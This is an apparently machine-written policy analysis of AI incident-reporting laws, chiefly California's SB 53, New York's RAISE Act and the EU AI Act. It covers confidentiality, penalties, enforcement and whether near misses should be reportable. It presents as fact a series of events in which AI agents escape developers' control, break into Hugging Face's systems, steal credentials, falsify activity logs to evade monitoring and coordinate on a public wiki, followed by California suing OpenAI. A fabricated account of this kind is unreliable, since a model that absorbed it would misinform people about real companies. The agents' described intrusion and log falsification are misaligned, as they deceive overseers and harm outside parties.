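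With only a few incidents a year, the most useful summary would probably combine an exact total, two or three broad categories and a list of such lessons drawn from several years. Anonymity should become easier to preserve as more companies train frontier models. Wider reporting of safety incidents would also help, because more cases would make each one harder to identify. A panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended this expansion in November 2026, but the recommendations listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* do not include opening the reports to the public.

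### For and against confidentiality

The Legislature's argument from security is persuasive while a danger lasts. Critics can accept it and still ask why the exemption never expires.

A second argument for confidentiality is that companies may write more frankly if they know that customers, competitors and journalists won't read their reports. Aviation provides some support for this. Pilots send confidential safety reports to a program run by NASA, which removes identifying details before making the reports available. But that program is voluntary and receives enough reports to hide each pilot among thousands of others. SB 53 requires companies to report but allows them to do so in half a page, so confidentiality helps only if it leads them to provide more than the minimum.

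Confidentiality also offers companies little protection from the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53 and can see the reports. A company worried about a lawsuit therefore has a reason to be brief even if the public can't read its report. Limiting liability would address that fear more directly. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software vendor, the White House task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. The drawback is that a careless company could escape consequences by reporting the incidents it causes.

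Investigators have their own reasons for secrecy. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's Attorney General opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and then served the company with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. If an incident report had become public at that stage, witnesses could have adjusted their accounts to fit it. This reason is also temporary, and it became much weaker in November, when the state set out its allegations in a public complaint.

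The main objection to confidentiality is that the public can't check whether developers are obeying the law. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the act provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement dependent on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) likewise says that companies decide how, when and what to report. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record, but reports that only officials can read don't provide one.

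GovAI adds that the public learned about the recent incidents only from independent researchers and from disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. It concludes that reporting regimes have important gaps. That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because where reports are confidential, the public would hear nothing from the authorities even if every company had reported on time.

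Defenders of confidentiality can reply that officials do the checking on the public's behalf. According to the complaint in the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, as IBTimes UK describes it, the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. If that is true, the public knew about no more than a third of them. Investigators with legal powers found out about the rest, which supports the defenders' argument. But the public learned of the gap only because the state sued, and most companies will never face such a lawsuit. OpenAI disputes that it was secretive. Its spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behavior. No court has ruled on the allegations, and many of the 80 events may not have been reportable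 under SB 53.

Cal OES could answer much of the objection without releasing any reports. When an incident is already public, the agency could confirm whether and when the developer filed a report, as the Commission partly did for OpenAI. This would not reveal trade secrets or help attackers. If the public doesn't know about an incident, however, confirming a report would disclose the incident itself. In those cases the public has to rely on Cal OES, which has to rely largely on the developer.

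## Penalties and enforcement

A large frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident in California risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, by suing the company. Cal OES receives the reports but can't fine anyone. Section 22757.15 of SB 53 makes the amount depend on severity, so a report two days late should bring a much smaller penalty than a deliberate cover-up.

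The California Legislature did not define "violation" or set a daily penalty, so it is unclear whether a report that is a year late counts as one violation or many. The more natural reading is that it counts as one, because the penalty is for failing to report "an incident". But a single episode can break several of the act's rules. Suppose a company promises in its published framework to tell senior managers within a day of any sign that a model is deceiving its monitors. An engineer's warning sits unread for a month, the company then misses the 15-day deadline, and it later tells customers that no model has ever evaded its monitoring. The company could be fined up to $3 million for breaking its framework, failing to report and making a misleading statement.

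SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to report critical safety incidents but does not penalize them for failing to do so. The Attorney General might still be able to enforce the duty through California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful business practices. The state's courts allow the Attorney General to use that law against companies that break other statutes, and SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies in place. The Attorney General could therefore ask a court to order a smaller developer to file its report and to pay up to $2,500 per violation. The company would reply that the legislature deliberately spared it from penalties, which is a better argument against the payment than against the order to file.

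New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Polk (2026), a law firm. These penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, and the RAISE Act gives private individuals no right to sue. The new office in the Department of Financial Services has a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for large developers that fail to keep a current disclosure statement on file or pay their share of the office's costs. This daily penalty does not apply to late incident reports. Illinois's civil penalty also applies only to large frontier developers.

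Davis Polk also points out that New York's RAISE Act bans false statements about catastrophic risk but provides no way to enforce that ban. If a large developer filed its incident report on time but knowingly understated the danger, California could seek a penalty for the false statement. New York's Attorney General would probably have to argue that a misleading report does not satisfy the act's reporting requirement.

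### Fines and investigations in the EU

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit is the higher one for providers with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 million could face a fine of up to 30 per cent of its turnover. California's $1 million penalty would not apply to that company.

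Press reports sometimes give the maximum fines for other parts of the Act, which are not the rule for a frontier developer that fails to report under Article 55. For example, ABC Color mentions fines of up to €35 million for prohibited uses of AI and €15 million for breaches involving high-risk systems.

The Commission can impose a fine only if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and give the provider a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The unclear definition of a serious incident could help a provider avoid a fine, since a reasonable mistake about whether property damage was "serious" may not be negligent.

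The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, not the Code of Practice. A signatory might miss the Code's five-day deadline for reporting stolen model weights when the theft causes none of the Act's four harms. The Commission could treat this as evidence that the company's reporting procedures are inadequate, but would find it hard to fine the company for missing the deadline alone.

The Commission's power to fine these providers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the reporting duty. It probably can't fine a provider for a failure that ended before then. But if a provider should have reported an incident in June 2026 and still had not by September, the Commission could argue that the failure continued after its power began. Providers also have a grace period until August 2027 for models already on the market when the duty began.

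The Commission can also investigate providers, using Article 91 to request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If the information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, either directly or through independent experts, and demand access to do so. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a provider for refusing access or giving misleading answers, under the same limits as for failing to report.

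The Commission began using these powers quickly. On 1 September, it confirmed that it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, according to ABC Color. The Code's drafters expected the systemic risk rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies, so some of the requests probably concerned the Act's other duties for general-purpose models. A request does not mean the Commission suspects a provider of hiding an incident.

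The Commission has also followed up on the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its spokesperson stressed in September that incident reports must accurately describe the measures a company proposes. ABC Color mentions no fine or finding against either company.

### The maximums for a $20 billion developer

Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion fails to report one incident that every law covers. The table shows the most it could pay for that one violation.

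| Law | Maximum | Share of annual turnover | Time to earn that much revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.005 per cent | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.005 per cent | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.015 per cent | 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3 per cent | 11 days |

The EU maximum is 600 times California's. But a company decides whether to report based on the penalty it expects, which also depends on the chance of getting caught. If it thinks an enforcer has a one in ten chance of discovering the missing report and obtaining the maximum, its expected penalty is $100,000 in California and $60 million in the EU.

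Suppose the company also believes that reporting would cost it $5 million in legal work and delays. California's penalty alone would then give it no financial reason to report, even if it were certain to get caught, whereas the EU's penalty would. In practice, the difference may be smaller, because the Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for one missing report. The Commission has had the power to fine for only a few months, so companies have no track record for estimating a typical fine.

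If the public learns that a company hid an incident, the company may lose customers and face lawsuits that cost far more than $1 million, in addition to the penalty for failing to report. In the EU, losing the right to sell a model could be worse than a fine.

California's low maximum is therefore a weak deterrent by itself, particularly for an incident that the company expects to stay secret.

### How an enforcer could find an unreported incident

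To win a penalty for a missing report under SB 53, the Attorney General has to show that an event at a large developer met one of the four tests, that the developer discovered it, and that no report arrived in time. The last point is easy to check in Cal OES's files, but the date of discovery is usually harder to prove because the only evidence comes from the company's own records and staff.

Employees are the best source for that date, and those SB 53 protects can report what they know to the Attorney General. New York's act has no such protections, as Davis Polk notes, although the state's general employment law protects some whistleblowers.

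Victims and outside researchers can usually prove that something happened, but not when the developer found out. Hugging Face could describe the break-in to its systems in detail, but could not tell from its logs when OpenAI's staff first understood that their agents were responsible. The researchers who found the German wiki had the same limitation. Evidence from victims and researchers can still prompt an investigation, and a victim that sues may obtain the developer's internal records through the court.

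Companies sometimes reveal when they identified an incident. On 30 July, Anthropic published an account of three incidents it had identified on 24 July. If any of them had been reportable in California, the Attorney General could have worked out from the post that the report was due by about 8 August. But companies often disclose late, sometimes only after outside researchers have found the incident, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

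On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing safety incidents and promised to favor transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If it keeps that promise, enforcers will have more public statements to compare with the reports they receive. A company that has already missed a reporting deadline has an incentive to stay silent, since a public account of the incident would expose the missing report.

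SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to require documents from a developer, so when nobody volunteers the information, California relies on the Attorney General's general power to issue subpoenas.

The Attorney General also needs staff who can judge whether, for example, a model's deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta is building his office's expertise through an AI oversight program.

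Enforcement also depends on Attorney General Bonta's willingness to sue, because no one else can seek SB 53's penalty. Bonta sued OpenAI even though suing an AI company may be politically difficult in a state whose budget depends on the industry. AI-related venture capital in California reached $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

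### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta filed the lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, after an investigation that began in September. Reuters describes it as the first by a state over the attacks by AI agents. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others whom the state may name later.

The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its experimental models closely and tested them in secure environments, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The state also alleges that the company allowed agents to enter other organizations' systems without authorization.

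The second claim is for public nuisance, a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing puts anyone with an internet-connected system at risk, and that this risk outweighs the social value of the tests. OpenAI will probably dispute whether a risk to people whose systems its agents never entered is enough to support the claim. The Hugging Face break-in directly affected only one company, so the state's case is likely to depend on the wider pattern of incidents.

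The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties. The requested penalty is $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted a violation for each customer a misleading statement reached. With a million customers and one defendant, it would be $2.5 billion. The court could also find no violations.

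#### The reporting duty

The lawsuit does not appear to include a separate claim that OpenAI broke SB 53's reporting duty. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute. The penalties IBTimes UK describes also come from the Unfair Competition Law, not from SB 53, which allows penalties of up to $1 million.

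The state could still use SB 53 to support its first claim, because violating SB 53 could count as an unlawful business practice. The accounts by IBTimes UK, the Associated Press and CBS News do not mention this argument. A claim based on the reporting duty would have been awkward, because Cal OES had already said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

Other parts of SB 53 might fit the allegations better. The state says OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If the company had included those policies in its published framework, failing to follow them would violate the act even if no incident was reportable. But SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. The two claims the state chose also let it ask for a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, which may matter more to the state than a $1 million penalty.

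#### More than 80 losses of control

The complaint cites more than 80 losses of control during testing, which OpenAI itself reported to the state. IBTimes UK points out that this figure does not establish that there were 80 cyberattacks. Bonta's office has blurred the difference by calling the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", a phrase that appears in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). An agent that gets past a restriction inside a test environment may be out of control without attacking anyone.

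The state says it can't tell how serious most of these events were because OpenAI refused to provide details. The complaint alleges the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR.

Internal records matter because the date a developer discovered an incident can be disputed. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI's August technical report traces the discovery to the company's own alert on 19 July. A difference of a few days could decide whether a report was late under a law with a 72-hour deadline.

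#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. He also said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to.

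The point about other companies has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models entered systems without permission. But it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own safeguards. The published reports also only partly answer the complaint about missing detail. They describe the Hugging Face attack in detail, but the state is asking about dozens of other events.

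Pennsylvania, which has no frontier AI reporting law, has joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Reuters reports that several attorneys general are investigating breaches tied to OpenAI's models.

Bonta discussed the California lawsuit in his weekly newsletter on 22 November. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), which covers the newsletter, mentions no new filing. Under California's ordinary court rules, OpenAI has 30 days to respond after it is formally served with the complaint. It can deny the allegations or ask the judge to dismiss the claims as legally insufficient.

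## Whether events without serious harm should be reportable

Lawmakers drafting a reporting law must decide whether to require reports only after serious harm or also after near misses and warning signs, such as an agent that breaks out of a test environment but damages nothing. California, New York and Illinois each require harm in three of their four tests for a reportable incident, so the only warning sign a developer must report is a model's deception. Legislators in California and New York considered wider definitions in 2025.

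### The wider definitions of 2025

New York's 2025 bill required developers to report a "safety incident". The term covered any known case of critical harm (at least 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage) and four kinds of event that might not have hurt anyone:

1. a frontier model acting on its own in ways that no user requested;
2. theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
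3. a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
4. unauthorized use of a frontier model.

Developers would have had to report an event of these kinds only if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". An AI customer service agent that sends an unrequested email fits the first item, but the email is not evidence of such a risk. A developer would have had to report the theft of a model that can give expert help with a pathogen, even if nobody had yet fallen ill. A spokesman for the bill's Senate sponsor told San Francisco Public Press that the definition could include "events that haven't yet led to harm".

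California's SB 53 was also broader at first. The July 2025 draft had the same four tests but fewer conditions (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

| Test | July 2025 draft | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Any unauthorized access, modification or copying | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | Based on a risk to more than 100 people or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Based on a risk to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
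| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | Any deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

Other changes broadened the reporting duty. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to 50, and the final law requires every frontier developer to report, whereas the committee wanted to limit the bill to companies with more than $100 million in revenue. But the July draft would have required the developer to report three of the four hypothetical cases discussed earlier: the stolen weights, the agent that took $40 million and the model that hid changes to its own access. Under the added conditions, the developer does not have to report any of these three.

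The Hugging Face break-in would probably have been reportable too. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, and Hugging Face could have claimed damage to its property rights because the agents entered its systems and took credentials. The agents had also falsified activity logs. OpenAI could have disputed whether the agents did this to subvert its monitoring, but not whether the falsified logs showed a large enough increase in risk.

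The public record contains little explanation for the narrowing. The California State Assembly committee attributed the changes to opponents' concerns but did not link any particular concern to the incident definitions. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless amended.

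The injury requirement for weight thefts was added on 5 September, about a week before the final votes. Senator Wiener's communications director said the amendments resulted from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When San Francisco Public Press asked who had made individual edits and why, a spokesperson replied that the office was "unable to answer these questions". In March 2026, New York replaced its own definition with California's.

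### The case for reporting near misses

The main argument for wider reporting is that severe events are too rare to learn from. Mission Local reported that Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said in August 2026 that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met SB 53's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. The legislature had therefore set up a system to gather evidence on a kind of event that had not yet happened.

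Suppose that one in every 500 losses of control seriously injures someone, and that developers lose control of their agents 80 times a year, roughly the number OpenAI has admitted to. The average wait for a first injury would be:

500 ÷ 80 = 6.25 years

If one in 500 losses of control caused an injury, a law that required reports only of injuries would produce about one report for every 500 produced by a law that covered every loss of control. The one-in-500 rate is hypothetical, and nobody can estimate the real rate without also counting the harmless events.

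*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives two examples of industries that already take near misses into account. Basel II, a set of international banking rules, treats them as data for managing a bank's risks. In aviation, Annex 13 to the international civil aviation treaty requires investigations of near misses under a no-blame principle, so investigators look for causes and leave punishment to others. The comparison with AI is limited because aircraft of the same type fail in similar ways for decades, whereas an AI developer may replace a model within months. A lesson about one model may therefore not apply to the next, but lessons about test environments, passwords and alerts should last longer.

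Early reports could also prevent harm directly. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. If New York's 2025 definition had applied and the discovery had counted as evidence of increased risk, a report would have been due within 72 hours, by 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. An official reading the report might not have seen the danger in that time, since OpenAI's own responders did not. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents had done and decide how dangerous it was, which nobody did before testing resumed.

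The argument for reporting events without serious harm is strongest for stolen model weights. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that anyone with full control of a model can train its safeguards away. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute said a theft should be "a huge, huge red flag for authorities". Theft is also easy to define and should be rare, so the usual objections to near-miss reporting hardly apply. California's decision to require a report only after a theft leads to injury is hard to defend, because by then the thieves have already used the model.

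The 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave critics of the law concrete cases. As far as anyone has disclosed, none led to a mandatory report in California. According to NPR, California's complaint against OpenAI alleges more losses of control at the company than outside researchers had found. KQED points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it.

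Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has criticized the veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047, more than SB 53 itself. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he told Mission Local in September 2026, adding that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. That is plausible, because the bill would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and its list of qualifying events closely resembled New York's. OpenAI could still have disputed how much the incident increased the risk. In July, after the break-in, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not regard the work as finished.

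In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues predict that incidents in which models exploit unknown flaws or enter outside databases will become more frequent and more consequential. They see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and they say California still needs to get "sufficient information on serious incidents" to the government. This implies that the government may now receive too little information. But the study's summary leaves open whether an incident can be serious without causing harm, so it does not settle how far the reporting duty should extend.

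### Objections and replies

The first problem in drafting a wider rule is vagueness. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* cites a finding by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, that laws and databases differ on whether near misses count as AI incidents and whether actual harm is necessary. Under New York's 2025 wording, for example, two companies whose agents escaped in the same way could disagree about whether the escape was demonstrable evidence of increased risk, and the company that decided it wasn't would not file a report.

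Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 for addressing demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. It adds that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behavior, and that the law's reporting provisions are meant to produce the information lawmakers need to refine the rules. That purpose weakens the paper's defense of the law, because a definition that excluded every publicly known incident of 2026 is poorly suited to gathering this information.

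Legislators can reduce the vagueness by describing events instead of risks. An engineer can check the logs to see whether "a model entered a computer system outside the test environment without authorization," whereas deciding whether "an incident increased the risk of catastrophe" requires a forecast. But the more concrete wording also covers trivial events, such as an agent guessing the password to an abandoned website.

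One concern about making events without serious harm reportable is the volume of reports. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes ways for agents to file reports themselves, but warns that such a system needs filters to prevent large numbers of spurious reports. Cal OES made a related point when it defended SB 53, saying the law was not intended to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

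The number of reports would depend on what counts as one event. METR found that agents had falsified a record in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. If the same share held for a test with 10,000 agents, a rule that counted each falsification separately would produce at least 700 reports, while a rule that let the developer group everything with the same cause would produce one. If six large developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, Cal OES would receive 480 reports, or about nine a week. A small team could read that many but not investigate them all.

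Legal exposure is a more serious objection because it affects whether companies look for incidents at all. Anthropic chose to search 481 million transcripts. If each near miss in them had created a duty to report and a possible lawsuit, its lawyers might have advised a smaller search. California's case against OpenAI has probably added to this worry, because the company's own admission of more than 80 losses of control is now a central allegation in the complaint. The White House task force shares the concern and has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents.

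A pilot in the United States who reports an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential program within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the event involved a crime or an accident. A similar rule for AI developers could bar the state from using a near-miss report as evidence against the company that filed it, if the company filed promptly. Investigators would still have access to the underlying logs, and the protection would not cover deliberate concealment or harm to other people. Such a rule might have protected OpenAI for its report of the 5 July episode but not for the attack that followed.

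Companies also object to the cost. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*, OpenAI warned Governor Newsom about the cost of fragmented regulation in an August 2025 letter. At a hearing, Republican legislator Diane Dixon asked Wiener how the state could know that SB 53 would not stifle innovation. He replied that safety and innovation were compatible and doing nothing would invite a much stronger reaction if something went badly wrong.

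The cost argument against incident reporting is fairly weak. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer bears the cost only when an event occurs, and that requirements can vary with severity. If assessing an event and writing a short report takes 20 hours, 80 reports would take 1,600 hours, less than a year's work for one employee. That expense would be negligible for a company with billions in revenue, but it might be significant for a frontier developer with 30 staff. Monitoring the agents and searching their logs costs more, but a careful developer should be doing both anyway.

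### Different duties for different events

The choice is not limited to two options. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identified seven things that designers have to decide:

- the goal of the policy;
- who sends and who receives reports;
- which types of incident to include;
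- how far a risk must have materialized;
- whether and how to enforce reporting;
- whether reporters are anonymous;
- what happens after a report.

A legislature that wants to punish negligence needs compulsory reports of harm that name the company. If it wants to learn from near misses, it may get better information from a voluntary channel run by an agency that cannot impose penalties. SB 53 mixes the two approaches. Developers report to an emergency office, but the Attorney General, who can sue them, may see the reports. The July 2025 draft would have sent the reports straight to the Attorney General.

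A tiered law could keep the present duty for serious harm and add lighter ones below it, as in this example.

| Event | What the developer files | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious harm, or an immediate danger of it | Full report | Within 24 to 72 hours |
| No serious harm, but someone copied the weights without authorization, or a model entered outside systems or disabled its monitoring | Short report | Within 15 days |
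| A model broke a restriction but stayed inside the test environment | Number of events and any patterns | Every three months |

The Hugging Face break-in would fall in the second row, as would the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody had used the copy. Many of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control might belong in the third row, where they would appear as a total with a few paragraphs on causes. Large frontier developers already send Cal OES a summary of internal risks every three months, so reports in the last row would need no new channel.

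Definitions would still be a problem with tiers, because a company could assign an embarrassing event to a lower tier. But the event would at least be counted, and if the count doubled, an official could ask why. Under the present law, the company can decide that the event is not reportable and file nothing.

Short reports also need enough detail to be useful. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a report template that covers the system's name and version, its level of autonomy, the tools it could use, the safeguards in place and possible contributing factors. These details matter more for a near miss than for an accident, because there is no injury or damage to describe and the report's value lies in explaining what failed.

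Evaluators have started to check separately whether reporting systems cover near misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses whether a jurisdiction has an official reporting channel, whether it has a legal duty to report, and whether that duty explicitly covers near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks. SB 53 clearly meets the first two criteria. It meets the third only if its deception test counts, which it arguably does because a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way may be a precursor of a major risk.

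### OpenAI's proposal

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing its link to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. The headline slightly overstates the reversal. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but the company's August 2025 letter to the governor did not mention SB 53 by name, according to Diario TI.

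The company wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defines these as behavior that "could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise" that party's private information. It also asks for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

This definition is wider than most of SB 53 because it uses the word "could", so conduct can qualify even if nobody is harmed. The word "and" narrows it by requiring the conduct to threaten both security controls and confidential information.

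The Hugging Face break-in fits easily, because the agents used stolen credentials to look for another company's private information. Some earlier warning signs might also fit, such as agents in training gaining internet access without permission, if their behavior suggested they could break into someone else's systems.

The activity on the German wiki mostly falls outside the definition. The wiki's pages were public, so agents that posted messages there did not need to bypass security or obtain confidential information. The reported attempts to exploit flaws in the site would count if they could have exposed private data, such as users' passwords. The many thousands of ordinary edits would not, even though they were the clearest sign that agents were working together outside OpenAI's control.

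The definition would not cover hackers stealing a model's weights from its developer, because the hackers' conduct is not the model's and the confidential information belongs to the developer, not a third party. It would also not cover a model copying out its own weights, because the information would still be the developer's. The separate request for stronger internal security might make both events less likely, but would not make either reportable. Strangely for a safety law, the definition might also exclude a model's unsupervised attack that wiped a hospital's records without exposing them.

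Constantin and Diario TI both describe the proposal as creating a duty to monitor, and neither mentions a duty to report what the monitoring finds. If California had adopted it before July 2026 and changed nothing else, OpenAI would have had to watch its agents more closely and might have stopped them sooner, but it would have had no new obligation to tell Cal OES about the break-in. The proposal as described would therefore not address one of the main criticisms of the law after the incident, which was that no report was mandatory.

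The proposal would still fill a gap, since SB 53 does not require any particular kind of monitoring. It also answers part of the objection about legal exposure, because a wide reporting duty alone rewards companies for not looking for incidents, and a monitoring duty would make them look. But if California required only monitoring, the results would stay inside the company. Legislators could require developers to monitor for conduct that could compromise someone else's systems and to report any that did. That would cover the Hugging Face break-in without requiring a report each time an agent scanned a network. Stolen weights would need a separate provision.

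### Bills and other routes to a wider duty

None of the sources cited here describes a bill that would change SB 53's four tests or create a federal duty to report AI incidents. Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI safeguards in autumn 2026 and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In November, his expert panel recommended wider incident reporting, but the legislature would have to act on that recommendation.

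SB 53's annual review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the act "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but this is only partly true of incident reporting. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

New York may be able to collect some near-miss information without a new law, because its office can add reporting requirements by rule. But the act's example concerns information after a critical safety incident, so a developer could challenge a rule that covered events outside the four tests.

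Bonta and other attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in September 2026, urging it to regulate large AI models immediately. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, wants a federal AI safety institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, the kind of training he blames for the Hugging Face incident. Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws have asked AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said the pact should not replace government action.

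In February 2026, before the incidents came to light, Wiener said SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). If Congress copied the act without changing its tests for what must be reported, developers across the country would not have to report a theft of model weights until someone was hurt. If the federal law also overrode state laws, California and New York could no longer widen the duty.
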